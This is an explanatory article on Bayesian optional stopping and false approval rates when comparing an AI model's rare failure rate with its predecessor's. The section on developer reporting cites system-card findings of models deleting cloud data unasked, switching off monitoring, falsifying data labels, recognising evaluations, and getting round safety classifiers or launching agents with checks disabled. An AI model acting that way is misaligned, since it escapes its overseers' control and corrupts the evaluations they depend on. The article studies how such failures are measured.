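# Optional stopping with a posterior threshold when comparing models on rare failure rates

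## Deciding that a new model fails less often than the old one

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data. For example, a drug company might end a trial as soon as the drug looks effective. Statisticians have long known that this practice makes chance differences look real under ordinary significance tests. They still disagree about whether Bayesian statistics, which expresses conclusions as the probability that a claim is true, avoids the problem.

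The same question comes up when an evaluator tests a new AI model against the old one it might replace. She runs both models on prompts, conversations or tasks. Each run is a trial that the model either passes or fails, for example by deleting a file without permission. A model's failure rate is the share of trials it would fail if testing went on forever. The evaluator can't observe that rate, so she has to use the count of failures for each model to decide whether to approve the new model, reject it or run more trials. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't affect the next.

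One natural way to choose is to calculate the probability that the new model's failure rate is lower than the old one's, and to approve the new model once that probability is high enough.

### From counts to a probability

The calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the evaluator believes about a failure rate before the test. The data turn the prior into a posterior, which describes what she should believe afterwards. For a rate between 0 and 1, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, mostly because it makes the algebra easy. Beta(a, b) gives a rate p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and the probability of seeing x failures in n trials is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), with the failures added to a and the non-failures to b. Setting a = b = 1 gives a flat prior, which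 treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, apply this update to language models. In one case study, they ran OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts and kept a separate Beta distribution for each prompt's probability of refusal. The example below is cruder because it gives each model a single rate, averaged over whatever mix of prompts the evaluator uses.

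Suppose the new model fails 200 of 1,000 trials and the old model fails 230 of 1,000. Starting from flat priors, the posterior for the new model's failure rate is Beta(201, 801), with a mean of 20.1%, and the posterior for the old model's is Beta(231, 771), with a mean of 23.1%. The posterior probability that the new model fails less often is the probability that a rate drawn from its posterior is lower than a rate drawn from the old model's. Both posteriors are approximately normal at counts this large. Their means differ by 2.994 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the difference is 1.835 points. The mean difference is therefore 1.63 standard deviations above zero, which gives a probability of about 94.9% that the new model fails less often.

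So the new model is probably better, with a probability just short of 95%. Had it failed 199 times and not 200, the figure would have been 95.4%. The prior matters less here than a newcomer might expect. An evaluator who already believed that both rates were somewhere around 20%, and who expressed the belief as Beta(20, 80), would get 94.1% from the same data. (With only a handful of failures the choice of prior can matter a great deal more.)

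### Checking as the results come in

Trials take time and cost money, and the evaluator can update her posterior after any of them. Under the posterior-threshold rule she approves the new model the first time the posterior probability of being better reaches a set value, here 95%. Each occasion on which she checks the results and could end the test is a look. Three looks might go like this, with flat priors throughout:

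| Trials per model | Failures, new model | Failures, old model | Posterior probability of being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 104 | 115 | 79.9% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 230 | 94.9% |
| 1,500 | 300 | 345 | 97.7% |

She approves after 1,500 trials per model. This is optional stopping, because she used the numbers in the right-hand column to decide when to end the test. If the second look had come out at 95.4%, she would not have taken a third.

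The rule specifies when the evaluator should approve the new model but not when she should give up on it. If a look at the data is unconvincing, she runs more trials and looks again, which gives her another chance to approve. Unless she adds a separate rule for rejection, a test of a mediocre model ends either in approval or when the budget runs out.

### What the 95% refers to

A 95% threshold does not by itself guarantee that at most 5% of approvals will be mistakes, because "probability of being wrong" can mean several things.

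The posterior probability that the new model is better applies to one test and its counts. After seeing 300 failures from the new model and 345 from the old one, the evaluator gives the new model a 97.7% chance of being better.

The false approval rate, which statisticians call the Type I error rate, is the probability, before any results exist, that the rule will approve a new model whose failure rate is no lower than the old one's. For example, if both models failed 21.5% of the time, an evaluator who checked the results once, after 1,000 trials of each model, would approve the new one in about 5 tests out of 100. Statisticians usually compute this rate for models with equal failure rates, as here, because a new model that is worse would be approved less often.

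The share of wrong approvals is calculated over a developer's whole history of decisions. If a developer has approved 100 models and 12 of them were no better than the models they replaced, the share is 12%. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate.

The share of approvals that are mistakes can differ widely from the false approval rate. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) gives a calculation in which 30% of candidates are really better, the test approves 85% of those, and the false approval rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 candidates, the developer approves 255 of the 300 good ones and 35 of the 700 others, so 35 of 290 approvals are mistakes, or about 12%. If only 10% of candidates are better and the test stays the same, 45 of 130 approvals are mistakes, or about 35%. If 80% are better, the share drops below 2%. The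 evaluator cannot work out this share from the threshold or the false approval rate alone. She also needs to know how often the developer's new models are improvements, which is rarely measured.

Much of the confusion comes from notation. Practitioners who want a 5% error rate commonly set the posterior threshold at one minus that rate, or 95%, which treats the error rate and the remaining 5% of posterior probability as the same quantity. Schultzberg and Frånberg point out that the two coincide only with a flat prior and a sample size fixed in advance. Once the evaluator may stop early, the false approval rate rises above 5% even though the threshold is still 95%.

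### Where companies use the rule

The rule comes from commercial A/B testing, in which a company shows version A of a page or product to some users and version B to others. A platform displays the "probability that B beats A", and the experimenter ships B when that probability passes 95%. The evaluator's problem is statistically the same, except that A/B tests count successes, such as purchases or sign-ups, instead of failures, so a higher rate is better.

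Schultzberg and Frånberg, who work on Spotify's experimentation platform, sort Bayesian A/B methods by the guarantees they provide. Their lowest tier is for methods that yield a proper posterior but don't bound false approvals, and it includes any rule that stops on a posterior probability. They write that many commercial systems, such as Eppo and Statsig, operate in this tier by default. The tier also includes a rule introduced by the platform VWO, under which the experimenter stops once the expected loss from choosing the wrong version falls below a tolerance. That rule is meant to limit the average loss from a mistake, so its defenders can reasonably say that they never set out to limit false approvals.

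People who stop at a posterior threshold do not always know how often this produces false positives. The post *Bayesian A/B testing is not immune to peeking* is by someone who was building a testing framework at RevenueCat, a subscription-software company, and had read more than once that a Bayesian experimenter can stop at any time. The author simulated two identical versions, checked the results after every 100 observations, and declared a winner as soon as either version passed a 95% posterior threshold. The false positive rate reached 80%.

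Applying the rule to AI models instead of web pages requires no new mathematics, and parts of the method already exist. Kher and colleagues update their posteriors after every response and use them to choose the next prompt. On the two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, their greedy method needed 43–44% fewer responses on average. It helped little on the harmful prompts, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. However, they aim to estimate behaviour with fewer responses and do not propose approving a model once a posterior crosses a threshold.

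### How developers report low failure rates

AI developers publish comparisons of the kind the rule would need. The most detailed recent one is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model it began to release in September 2026. OpenAI tested whether Astra would misbehave less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI staff used it as a coding agent. It took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and had each model write a new final turn while another language model simulated the responses of the software tools. An automated monitor graded the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

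Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher, a rate of 0.063%, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. Flags at severity 1 or 2 were far more common in the same exercise, occurring in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. An evaluator comparing the models on flags at severity 3 or higher therefore has only 107 flags to learn from, in more than 108,000 runs.

With flat priors, and with every run treated as an independent trial, counts of 34 against 73 give a posterior probability above 99.9% that the new model is better. This figure is rough because both models worked on the same tasks and the monitor can make mistakes, but the comparison is not close. Reaching that conclusion requires the counts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter public version, describes the result as roughly half as many flags on more than 54,000 tasks. That description would also fit counts of 3 against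 6, for which the posterior probability is only about 83%.

The system card also compares two models using very different numbers of trials. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave the models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). A hundred runs are enough to show that Sol's rate is high, but a model with Astra's rate would get through a hundred runs without a failure about 84% of the time, so there is a legitimate reason to test Astra for longer. However, if an evaluator extended the test to 10,000 runs because the first hundred had no failures, the results would have determined the length of the test. OpenAI does not say how Apollo chose either number of runs. Apollo put little weight on Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, because the model often reasoned that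 it was being evaluated and because the testing lasted only three days.

Anthropic tends to summarise such comparisons in words. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the rate of harmless responses to single requests as "slightly lower" than for Claude Opus 5, and the election-integrity results as also slightly lower but "within the margin of error". The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It gives no matching figure for an earlier model, so readers cannot compare the two.

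Neither OpenAI, in its two comparisons, nor Anthropic, in its summaries, states a stopping rule or reports approving a model because a posterior probability passed a threshold. OpenAI presents its simulation as an additional signal about the risk of internal use, and elsewhere in the card it reports uncertainty using confidence intervals and statistical significance. The 54,218 tasks appear to be a fixed collection of all the past work that met the conditions for replay, in which case there was no early stopping to disclose. But OpenAI does not say whether anyone checked the results partway through or could have ended the exercise sooner. A reader can calculate a posterior from the two counts, but calculating the false approval rate would require knowing when the evaluators looked at the results and what would have made them stop.

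## Why checking the posterior repeatedly raises false approvals

When failures are as common as in the worked example, approving at a posterior probability of 95% amounts to running an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. The timing of the checks matters because repeating a significance test as data come in raises its error rate. Statisticians calculated the increase in the 1960s, and their figures apply to the posterior-threshold rule with little change.

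### Two names for one rule

A one-sided significance test assumes that the two models have equal failure rates. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, that the new model would come out ahead by at least the observed margin. To find it, the evaluator divides the difference between the observed failure rates by its standard error, which gives the standardised difference, Z. For the earlier counts of 200 and 230 failures in 1,000 trials each, Z is about 1.63, which corresponds to a p-value of about 5.1%.

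The posterior uses the same two ingredients. Suppose the evaluator starts from a flat prior on the true difference between the two rates. If the data are approximately normal, her posterior for that difference is a normal curve centred on the observed gap, and its standard deviation is the standard error. The posterior probability of being better is the area under this curve above zero. The p-value is the area beyond the observed gap under a curve of the same shape centred on zero. One curve is the other slid sideways, so the two areas add up to 1:

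posterior probability of being better = Φ(Z) = 1 − p

Here Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Z. In the example it is 94.9%, the same as the Beta distributions gave earlier. A posterior above 95%, a p-value below 0.05 and a Z above 1.645 are therefore the same condition. Schultzberg and Frånberg note that the equality holds exactly when the variance of the outcomes is known, and approximately in large samples otherwise. Separate flat priors on the two failure rates do not produce an exactly flat prior on their difference, but with 200 or more failures per model the discrepancy is too small to notice.

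A p-value is a probability about the data, assuming equal failure rates, while a posterior is a probability about the rates, given the data. But an evaluator who approves at 95% and a colleague who approves at p below 0.05 will approve the same models after the same trial and make the same mistakes. Many Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping should not affect inferences from the data. Even if they are right, the number of models approved despite having equal failure rates stays the same.

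### Each look is another chance

Suppose both models fail 21.5% of the time and the evaluator runs them in pairs, one trial of each. The new model's lead is the number of failures by the old model minus the number by the new one. About 17% of pairs raise the lead by one, another 17% lower it by one, and the rest leave it unchanged. The lead therefore averages zero, but it tends to move further from zero as more pairs are run. Its standard deviation after n pairs is about 0.58√n.

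To approve, the evaluator needs a lead of 1.645 standard deviations, which is 22 failures after 500 pairs, 31 after 1,000 and 68 after 5,000. The required lead and the typical lead grow at the same pace, so the chance that the lead exceeds the requirement at any one of these points is about 5%.

About 5% of tests are above the line at each look, but they aren't always the same tests. Take 1,000 tests of equally good models, with looks after 500 and 1,000 pairs. About 50 tests are above the line at the first look and about 50 at the second, but only about 20 are above it both times. So 80 of the 1,000 models pass at one look or the other, and the false approval rate is 8%. In 30 of those 80 tests, the lead would have dropped back below the line by the second look, but the evaluator had already stopped. The rate rises only because a high value ends the test while a low one lets it continue.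 A third look after 1,500 pairs, which completes the schedule in the earlier example, brings the rate to about 10%.

Two independent looks would give a false approval rate of 9.75%. The actual rate is 8% because the second look includes all the data from the first, which makes the two correlated. The correlation between the values of Z after n and m pairs, where n < m, is √(n/m). It is 0.71 for looks at 500 and 1,000 pairs, and 0.995 for looks at 4,950 and 5,000. An extra look late in a long test therefore adds very little to the false approval rate.

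That formula depends only on the ratio of the two sample sizes. Going from 500 pairs to 1,000 adds about as much opportunity for a false approval as going from 5,000 to 10,000, so the opportunities grow with the logarithm of the sample size. If an evaluator checks constantly, then each time she doubles the data, roughly the same fraction of the tests that haven't yet crossed the threshold will falsely cross it.

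### What happens without a budget

An evaluator who can keep doubling the number of trials, with no rule for giving up, is certain to eventually approve a new model that is exactly as good as the old one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest swings of a sum of independent random steps with an average of zero. The typical size of such a sum grows like √n, but its record highs grow slightly faster, by an extra factor of about √(2 ln ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The standardised difference Z therefore keeps reaching new peaks of about that height. The factor is 1.97 at 1,000 pairs and 2.29 at a million. It grows very slowly but without limit, so Z eventually crosses any fixed line. A threshold of 99% or 99.99% would only delay the false approval.

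Two models are unlikely to have exactly equal failure rates. If the new model is even slightly worse, a false approval is no longer certain, even with unlimited data, because the model's lead drifts downwards in proportion to n while its random swings grow only a little faster than √n. In a test of realistic length, however, a slightly worse model is falsely approved almost as often as an equal one. For example, if the new model fails 21.6% of the time and the old one 21.5%, the drift after 5,000 trials of each is only about 0.12 standard deviations.

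### How large the effect is

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the size of the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Statisticians already knew about the danger in general terms. William Feller had suggested in 1940 that some of the striking results in card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception came from stopping at a favourable moment. But nobody had worked out whether the error rate became serious after a few tests or only after thousands.

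They considered an experimenter who tests after every new observation at the two-sided 5% level, so a large difference in either direction counts as significant. The table below gives the chance of at least one false positive. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces the figures for 10 to 100 looks, and *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives those for 5 and 1,000. The last column shows what the chance would be if the looks were independent.

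| Looks | Normal outcomes | Two-way outcomes | If looks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.2% | – | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | – | almost 100% |

Testing the data five times without adjustment nearly triples the error rate. In 1974, McPherson warned medical readers that ten unadjusted tests raise a nominal 5% error rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

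The column for normal outcomes shows the logarithmic growth. With each tenfold increase in the number of looks, roughly the same proportion of the tests that had not yet produced a false positive produce one, about 22% between 10 and 100 looks and about 25% between 100 and 1,000.

The "two-way" column is for observations with two possible results, like tosses of a fair coin. Its rates are lower because coin tosses are a coarse measure. Even five heads in a row give a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, so the first five looks cannot produce a false positive, and for some time afterwards each test rejects less than 5% of the time. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a blog post, checks this column by simulation, with 10,000 runs for each maximum sample size. It reports rates of 5.7%, 10.0%, 17.3% and 22.7% for 10, 20, 50 and 100 looks, close to the calculated values.

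If an evaluator looks only after every few hundred trials, with dozens of new failures each time, the false approval rate is closer to the column for normal outcomes. In the 2015 R-bloggers post *Is Bayesian A/B Testing Immune to Peeking?*, a data scientist at Stack Exchange simulated 20 days of an A/B test in which both versions of a page had a click rate of 0.1%. With about 10,000 views a day, there were only about ten clicks a day. A single test on the last day gave a false positive in 5.34% of runs, but 22.68% of runs had a p-value below 0.05 at the end of at least one day. The normal column gives 24.8% for 20 looks.

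A two-sided 5% test corresponds to a posterior threshold of 97.5% in either direction, so the 1969 figures do not apply directly to an evaluator who approves at 95% and only approves the new model. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated that rule, using normally distributed outcomes with a known standard deviation of 1. They ran 10,000 tests and checked each one after every 50 observations per version, up to 5,000, for a total of 100 looks. They counted an error only when the two versions were identical and the rule declared the new one the winner. They also simulated a new version that was better by 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to an improvement of about 8 percentage points for a model that fails 21.5% of the time. The last two columns come from those tests. Power is the share that stopped before the limit of 5,000.

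| Stopping rule | False approvals | Power | Average observations per version at stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, one-sided | 30.3% | 100.0% | 185 |
| Flat prior, posterior above 95% | 30.3% | 100.0% | 185 |
| Flat prior, posterior above 50%, after at least 350 observations | 50.1% | 99.6% | 350 |
| Flat prior, expected loss below 0.02 | 49.9% | 95.4% | 85 |
| Bayes factor above 20, prior standard deviation 0.2 | 1.9% | 100.0% | 502 |
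| Bayes factor above 20, prior standard deviation 0.4 | 1.6% | 100.0% | 525 |

The first two rows match because they describe the same rule, so the match confirms the algebra but adds no separate evidence. The 30.3% error rate is more informative, and its standard error over 10,000 runs is about half a percentage point. An evaluator who set a 95% threshold hoping for a 5% error rate would get a rate about six times as high.

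Even if the threshold is raised to 97.5%, about 19% of new models that are no better would still be approved with 100 looks. This is because, by symmetry, a little over half of the false positives in the 1969 table favour any one side.

The two rules that approve about half the time do so because each eventually picks whichever version is ahead, and when the versions are identical, the new one is ahead half the time. The expected-loss rule is VWO's and is not designed to limit false approvals.

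The last two rows use a Bayes factor instead of the posterior. It measures how many times more probable the data are if the versions differ than if they are the same, averaging over a prior for the size of the difference. When the versions are identical, a Bayes factor rarely grows large however often anyone checks it, and a threshold of 20 keeps false positives below 5%. The observed rates are lower still, partly because the Bayes factor counts differences in either direction, and only half of its false alarms favour the new version. The Bayes factor rules needed more than 500 observations per version to detect the real improvement, compared with 185 for the 95% posterior rule.

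The 80% false positive rate in *Bayesian A/B testing is not immune to peeking* is much higher than 30.3%, although both simulations used the same threshold and a flat prior. One reason is that either version could win there, which nearly doubles the opportunities for a false positive. The tests were probably much longer too, since the paper compares checking intervals from 100 observations to a million. With checks every 100 observations, a test long enough to include the longest interval would have had 10,000 looks. The false positive rate of a 95% threshold therefore depends on the schedule of looks, the maximum length of the test and which results count as errors.

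### What an informative prior changes

Some of these false approvals come very early. If the new model has failed 7 times and the old one 14 times after 50 trials of each, the posterior is already past 95%, and the new model appears to have halved the failure rate. An evaluator who knows that new models rarely improve that much might want a prior that makes her more sceptical of such results.

Suppose she believes that the true difference between the models is probably small, and expresses this as a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.84 percentage points. When failure rates are near 21.5%, this prior carries as much information as 1,000 trials of each model that came out exactly level. In general, with a prior worth n₀ trials per model, the posterior probability of being better passes 95% only when

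Z > 1.645 × √(1 + n₀/n)

where n is the number of real trials per model. The table gives the value of Z that the evaluator needs. A prior worth 100 trials is roughly as strong as the Beta(20, 80) priors in the earlier example.

| Trials per model | Flat prior | Prior worth 100 trials | Prior worth 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.645 | 2.33 | 5.46 |
| 500 | 1.645 | 1.80 | 2.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.645 | 1.73 | 2.33 |
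| 5,000 | 1.645 | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| 50,000 | 1.645 | 1.65 | 1.66 |

With the stronger prior, approval after 100 trials is almost impossible. A single look at 1,000 trials would falsely approve about 1% of equal models, and a single look at 5,000 about 3.6%. The protection fades as data accumulate because the line sinks back towards 1.645 while the record highs of Z keep rising. Z is still certain to cross the line in an unlimited test. In a limited test, the false approval rate depends on how the length of the test compares with the strength of the prior, and the method does not keep it below 5% or any other figure. Schultzberg and Frånberg write that informative priors shift the rate "but do not bound it".

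Developers usually expect a new model to be better than the last, and an informative prior that expresses this expectation, unlike a sceptical one, makes approval easier. Lee (2023), in *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting*, gives an example with only one look at the data. A company wants to show that fewer than 12% of patients suffer complications from a medical device, and claims success if the posterior probability of this exceeds 97.5%. If the true rate is exactly 12%, the company should succeed about 2.5% of the time. In Lee's simulations of a 100-patient trial, the false success rate was 1.5% with a flat prior and 7.6% with an optimistic prior whose mean was 4.8%. With 200 patients, the rates were 1.6% and 4.7%. A pessimistic prior with a mean of 14.9% kept the rate between 1.1% and 1.6% at all three sample sizes Lee tried, but in the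 150-patient trial the chance of detecting a device that really was safer fell from 87% to 78%.

Repeated looks would add to this. The Stack Exchange data scientist reports in the R-bloggers post that a more informative prior reduces the effect of peeking without removing it. The data scientist also reports that in preliminary simulations, which the post does not show, a prior that fitted the true rates poorly made the effect substantially worse.

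### Watching several failure rates at once

So far the evaluator has compared one failure rate, but in practice she might track deleted files, leaked passwords, false reports of completed work and a dozen other kinds of failure. If she approves the new model as soon as any one of these comparisons passes 95%, each category adds more opportunities for a false approval by chance. Schultzberg and Frånberg write that most A/B testing platforms work similarly, shipping a change when any metric crosses the threshold.

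Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, measured how the two kinds of repetition combine. In their setting, a hospital fits a model that predicts each patient's risk of a rare outcome, refers patients whose risk exceeds a threshold, and wants to know when it has enough data to trust those referrals. In one simulation, they constructed 40 patient profiles whose true risk lay exactly on the threshold. They counted how often an ordinary 95% interval for at least one profile excluded the threshold, which would wrongly suggest that the data had settled which side the patient was on. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated studies.

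| Looks | At least one of the 40 intervals excludes the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% |
| 4 | 53.9% |
| 8 | 65.1% |
| 12 | 70.6% |
| 20 | 76.2% |

At a single look, 40 independent intervals would have produced such an error 87% of the time. The actual figure was only 18.9% because all 40 predictions come from one fitted model with six coefficients, so they tend to be wrong together. In this respect, the 40 profiles behave like about four independent quantities. Going by the 1969 figures, four such quantities with 20 equally spaced looks would give about 68%. Foo and Chang instead made each sample larger than the last by a constant factor. Looks spaced this way overlap less, which may account for the rest of the 76.2%.

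These rates measure how often ordinary intervals appear to give a clear answer when the data don't support one, not how often patients are wrongly referred. Foo and Chang classify a patient exactly on the threshold as one to refer, so an interval wholly above it leads to the correct decision by their definition. When they widened the intervals to allow for the number of looks and profiles, the rate stayed at or below 0.5%.

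Results across failure categories in a model test are probably less correlated than predictions from a single equation. Schultzberg and Frånberg report a 30.3% false approval rate with 100 looks. If each of ten independent categories had that rate, an evaluator who approved a model for succeeding in any one category would approve 97% of models that were no better in any of them.

A stricter evaluator would approve a new model only when the posterior is above 95% in every category at the same look. A new model with the same failure rates as the old one would have to be above the threshold by chance in all ten categories at once, which would almost never happen if the categories were independent. The rule protects less against approving a model that is far better in nine categories and no better in the tenth. The nine clear the threshold quickly and stay above it, so approval depends on the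 tenth alone, which again has close to a 30% chance of crossing the threshold at some point in 100 looks. Requiring every category to pass also makes good models harder to approve. A model that is better in all ten categories, with an independent 80% chance of passing each, would pass all ten only 11% of the time.

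## The argument that stopping rules do not matter to a Bayesian

Many Bayesian statisticians accept that repeated checking produces these error rates but deny that the rates matter. In their view, an evaluator who has seen 300 failures from the new model and 345 from the old one should draw the same conclusion whether she planned 1,500 trials of each or stopped there because the posterior had just passed 95%. Nobody disputes the algebra behind this argument, but statisticians disagree about what follows from it.

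### Why the stopping rule drops out

The posterior depends on the data only through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data given each possible pair of failure rates. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not change the posterior, because the evaluator rescales the posterior to add up to 1.

A stopping rule adds one factor to the likelihood:

P(data, stop after n trials | rates) = P(data | rates) × P(stop after n trials | data, rates)

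If the decision to stop depends only on the data so far, the last factor is the same for every pair of rates. Under the posterior-threshold rule it equals 1, because the counts at each look determine whether the evaluator stops. If she tossed a coin after each look and stopped on heads, the factor would not be 1, but it would still be the same for every pair of rates. It cancels in both cases, so her posterior is the same as if she had fixed n in advance.

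Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's failure rate, p, is below 30%. She plans 20 trials and sees three failures. A colleague plans to stop at the third failure, which comes on trial 20. Her result has probability 1,140 p³(1 − p)¹⁷, and his has probability 171 p³(1 − p)¹⁷. His is smaller because his last trial had to be a failure. Starting from a flat prior, both get a Beta(4, 18) posterior and a 91.4% probability that the failure rate is below 30%.

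But their p-values differ. If the rate were exactly 30%, she would see three or fewer failures in 20 trials 10.7% of the time, and he would need 20 or more trials to reach a third failure 4.6% of the time. His result is therefore significant at the 5% level and hers is not, although their counts are the same.

Bayesians regard this difference as a defect of p-values. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihood contains all the evidence the data provide about the unknown rates. According to de Heide's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian learning* (2021), George Barnard was probably the first to state that stopping rules therefore do not matter. Dennis Lindley gave an informal proof for particular models in 1957, and James Berger and Robert Wolpert later used the likelihood principle to derive a general version that includes rules that stop at random.

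Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage brought the argument to psychologists in 1963. They wrote that a researcher may properly keep testing until the question is settled or until "time, money, or patience" runs out. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a blog post critical of their view, shows that they applied this even to a stopping criterion "that is sure to be satisfied sooner or later". A posterior threshold is such a criterion when the prior is flat and the two models are equally good.

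Harrell (2017) compares repeated looks at the data to identifying a distant object. A military program gives an 80% probability that the object is a tank. The object comes closer, some fog clears, and the probability rises to 90%. The earlier 80% is now irrelevant. On this view, the evaluator's earlier looks at the data are irrelevant for the same reason.

The argument holds only if the evaluator bases the decision to stop on the test data alone and keeps all of the data. If a manager ends the test because of a confidential report that the new model has been deleting customers' files, the decision to stop is evidence about the failure rate, and the extra factor no longer cancels. The argument also does not cover an evaluator who discards a bad first batch and starts again.

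### Armitage's objection

Peter Armitage objected to the argument several years before he published the error rates for repeated tests. In a discussion with Savage, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), he agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on a stopping rule. Savage, Lindley and David Cox counted this in favour of Bayesian methods, but Armitage said his own feeling "goes the other way". An investigator who deliberately stops once the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis will mislead anyone who does not know he did so. Statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion. *Who is allowed to cheat* similarly objects that a claim has not faced a stringent test if the researcher could keep trying until the data supported it.

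A better reply to Armitage is that a Bayesian who stops whenever she likes will still be right as often as her posteriors imply, if her prior is correct. Repeating that the posterior is the same whatever the stopping rule does not answer him, because he had already agreed to that.

### Why at most 5% of approvals are wrong if the prior is right

Suppose someone draws the two models' failure rates at random from the evaluator's prior. The evaluator tests the models, checks the posterior as often as she likes, and approves the new model if the probability that it is better reaches 95%. They repeat this many times, drawing new rates each time.

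Now sort the approvals by the exact data she had when she stopped. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is the proportion of cases with those data in which the new model really is better. She approved only when this was at least 95%, so at most 5% of the approvals in each group are wrong. The overall share is an average of these group shares, so it cannot exceed 5% either:

P(not better | approved) = E[P(not better | data at stopping) | approved] ≤ 5%

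Here E means the average over all the data on which she would approve. The proof does not use the number of looks. Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, prove the result for two medical treatments with yes-or-no outcomes, which is mathematically the same as the evaluator's problem.

This is compatible with the 30.3% false approval rate that Schultzberg and Frånberg found with 100 looks. They made the two versions identical in every test, while the proof averages over rates drawn from the prior. Two independent flat priors put the failure rates more than 10 percentage points apart 81% of the time and less than 1 point apart only 2% of the time. Most candidates are therefore so much better or worse than the old model that the test almost never makes a mistake, which keeps the average below 5%. A developer whose new models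 usually differ from the old ones by one or two percentage points cannot rely on that average.

### Rouder's simulation

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to demonstrate calibration in *Optional stopping: No problem for Bayesians* (2014). He was answering researchers who had simulated data with no real effect and found that optional stopping made misleading Bayes factors more common.

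In one of his examples, the observations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Under the null hypothesis their mean is 0, and under the alternative the mean is itself drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the posterior odds in favour of the alternative after n observations with average x̄ are

exp(n²x̄² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1)

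With ten observations averaging 0.8, the odds are about 5.5 to 1 for the alternative. Rouder generated 20,000 data sets under each hypothesis and grouped them by their calculated odds. If the calculation is calibrated, data sets with odds of 5.5 to 1 should come from the alternative 5.5 times as often as from the null, and they did, to within simulation error. He then repeated the simulation with optional stopping, collecting observations until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or he had 25 observations. The calculated odds were still correct.

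Etz, in *Sunday Bayes*, a series of summaries of Bayesian papers, explains why this argument can look wrong at first. Optional stopping greatly changes how often each value of the odds occurs, and strong results for the wrong hypothesis become more common. But the same values also become more common when they favor the right hypothesis, and the ratio between the two frequencies stays the same. Rouder objected that his opponents fixed which hypothesis was true and counted misleading results, when a Bayesian should fix the result and ask how often it is right.

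In every run of the simulation, Rouder drew the true mean from the prior that he used to analyse the data. The simulation therefore checks the calibration theorem, and a correctly programmed version could hardly have contradicted it. He did not test what happens when the analyst's prior poorly describes the effects that actually occur, though he did warn that posterior odds mean little if neither model is a useful description of the data.

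### What it means to handle optional stopping

Armitage and Rouder could both be right because they were asking for different properties. De Heide, Allard Hendriksen and Peter Grünwald distinguished three such properties in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018).

Stopping-rule independence means the same data lead to the same posterior regardless of why the experimenter stopped. Posterior calibration means that, among all results with posterior odds of 19 to 1, the favoured hypothesis is true 19 times for each time it is false, averaged over the prior. Frequentist robustness means that the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis stays below a set limit no matter how the experimenter decides when to stop.

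The posterior-threshold rule has stopping-rule independence and is calibrated for candidates that follow the prior. It lacks frequentist robustness, so a developer using it cannot promise that at most 5% of equally good models will get through.

Some Bayes factor tests do limit the false approval rate under optional stopping, but a threshold of 20 guarantees a 5% limit in general only if the null hypothesis completely specifies the distribution of the data. The hypothesis that the models have equal failure rates doesn't, because both rates could be 1% or both could be 21.5%. For such a hypothesis, the general guarantee applies only to the false approval rate averaged over the prior on the common failure rate, so the false approval rate could exceed 5% at some failure rates.

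### Why one posterior gets stuck and the other does not

Edwards, Lindman and Savage considered an experimenter who keeps sampling until the data support a conclusion chosen in advance. They wrote that if you collect data until your posterior probability for a true hypothesis has fallen to 1%, "99 times out of 100 you will never make it". Yet an evaluator with a flat prior and an unlimited budget is certain to approve a new model that is exactly as good as the old one, because a flat prior is a different kind of prior from the one their result assumes.

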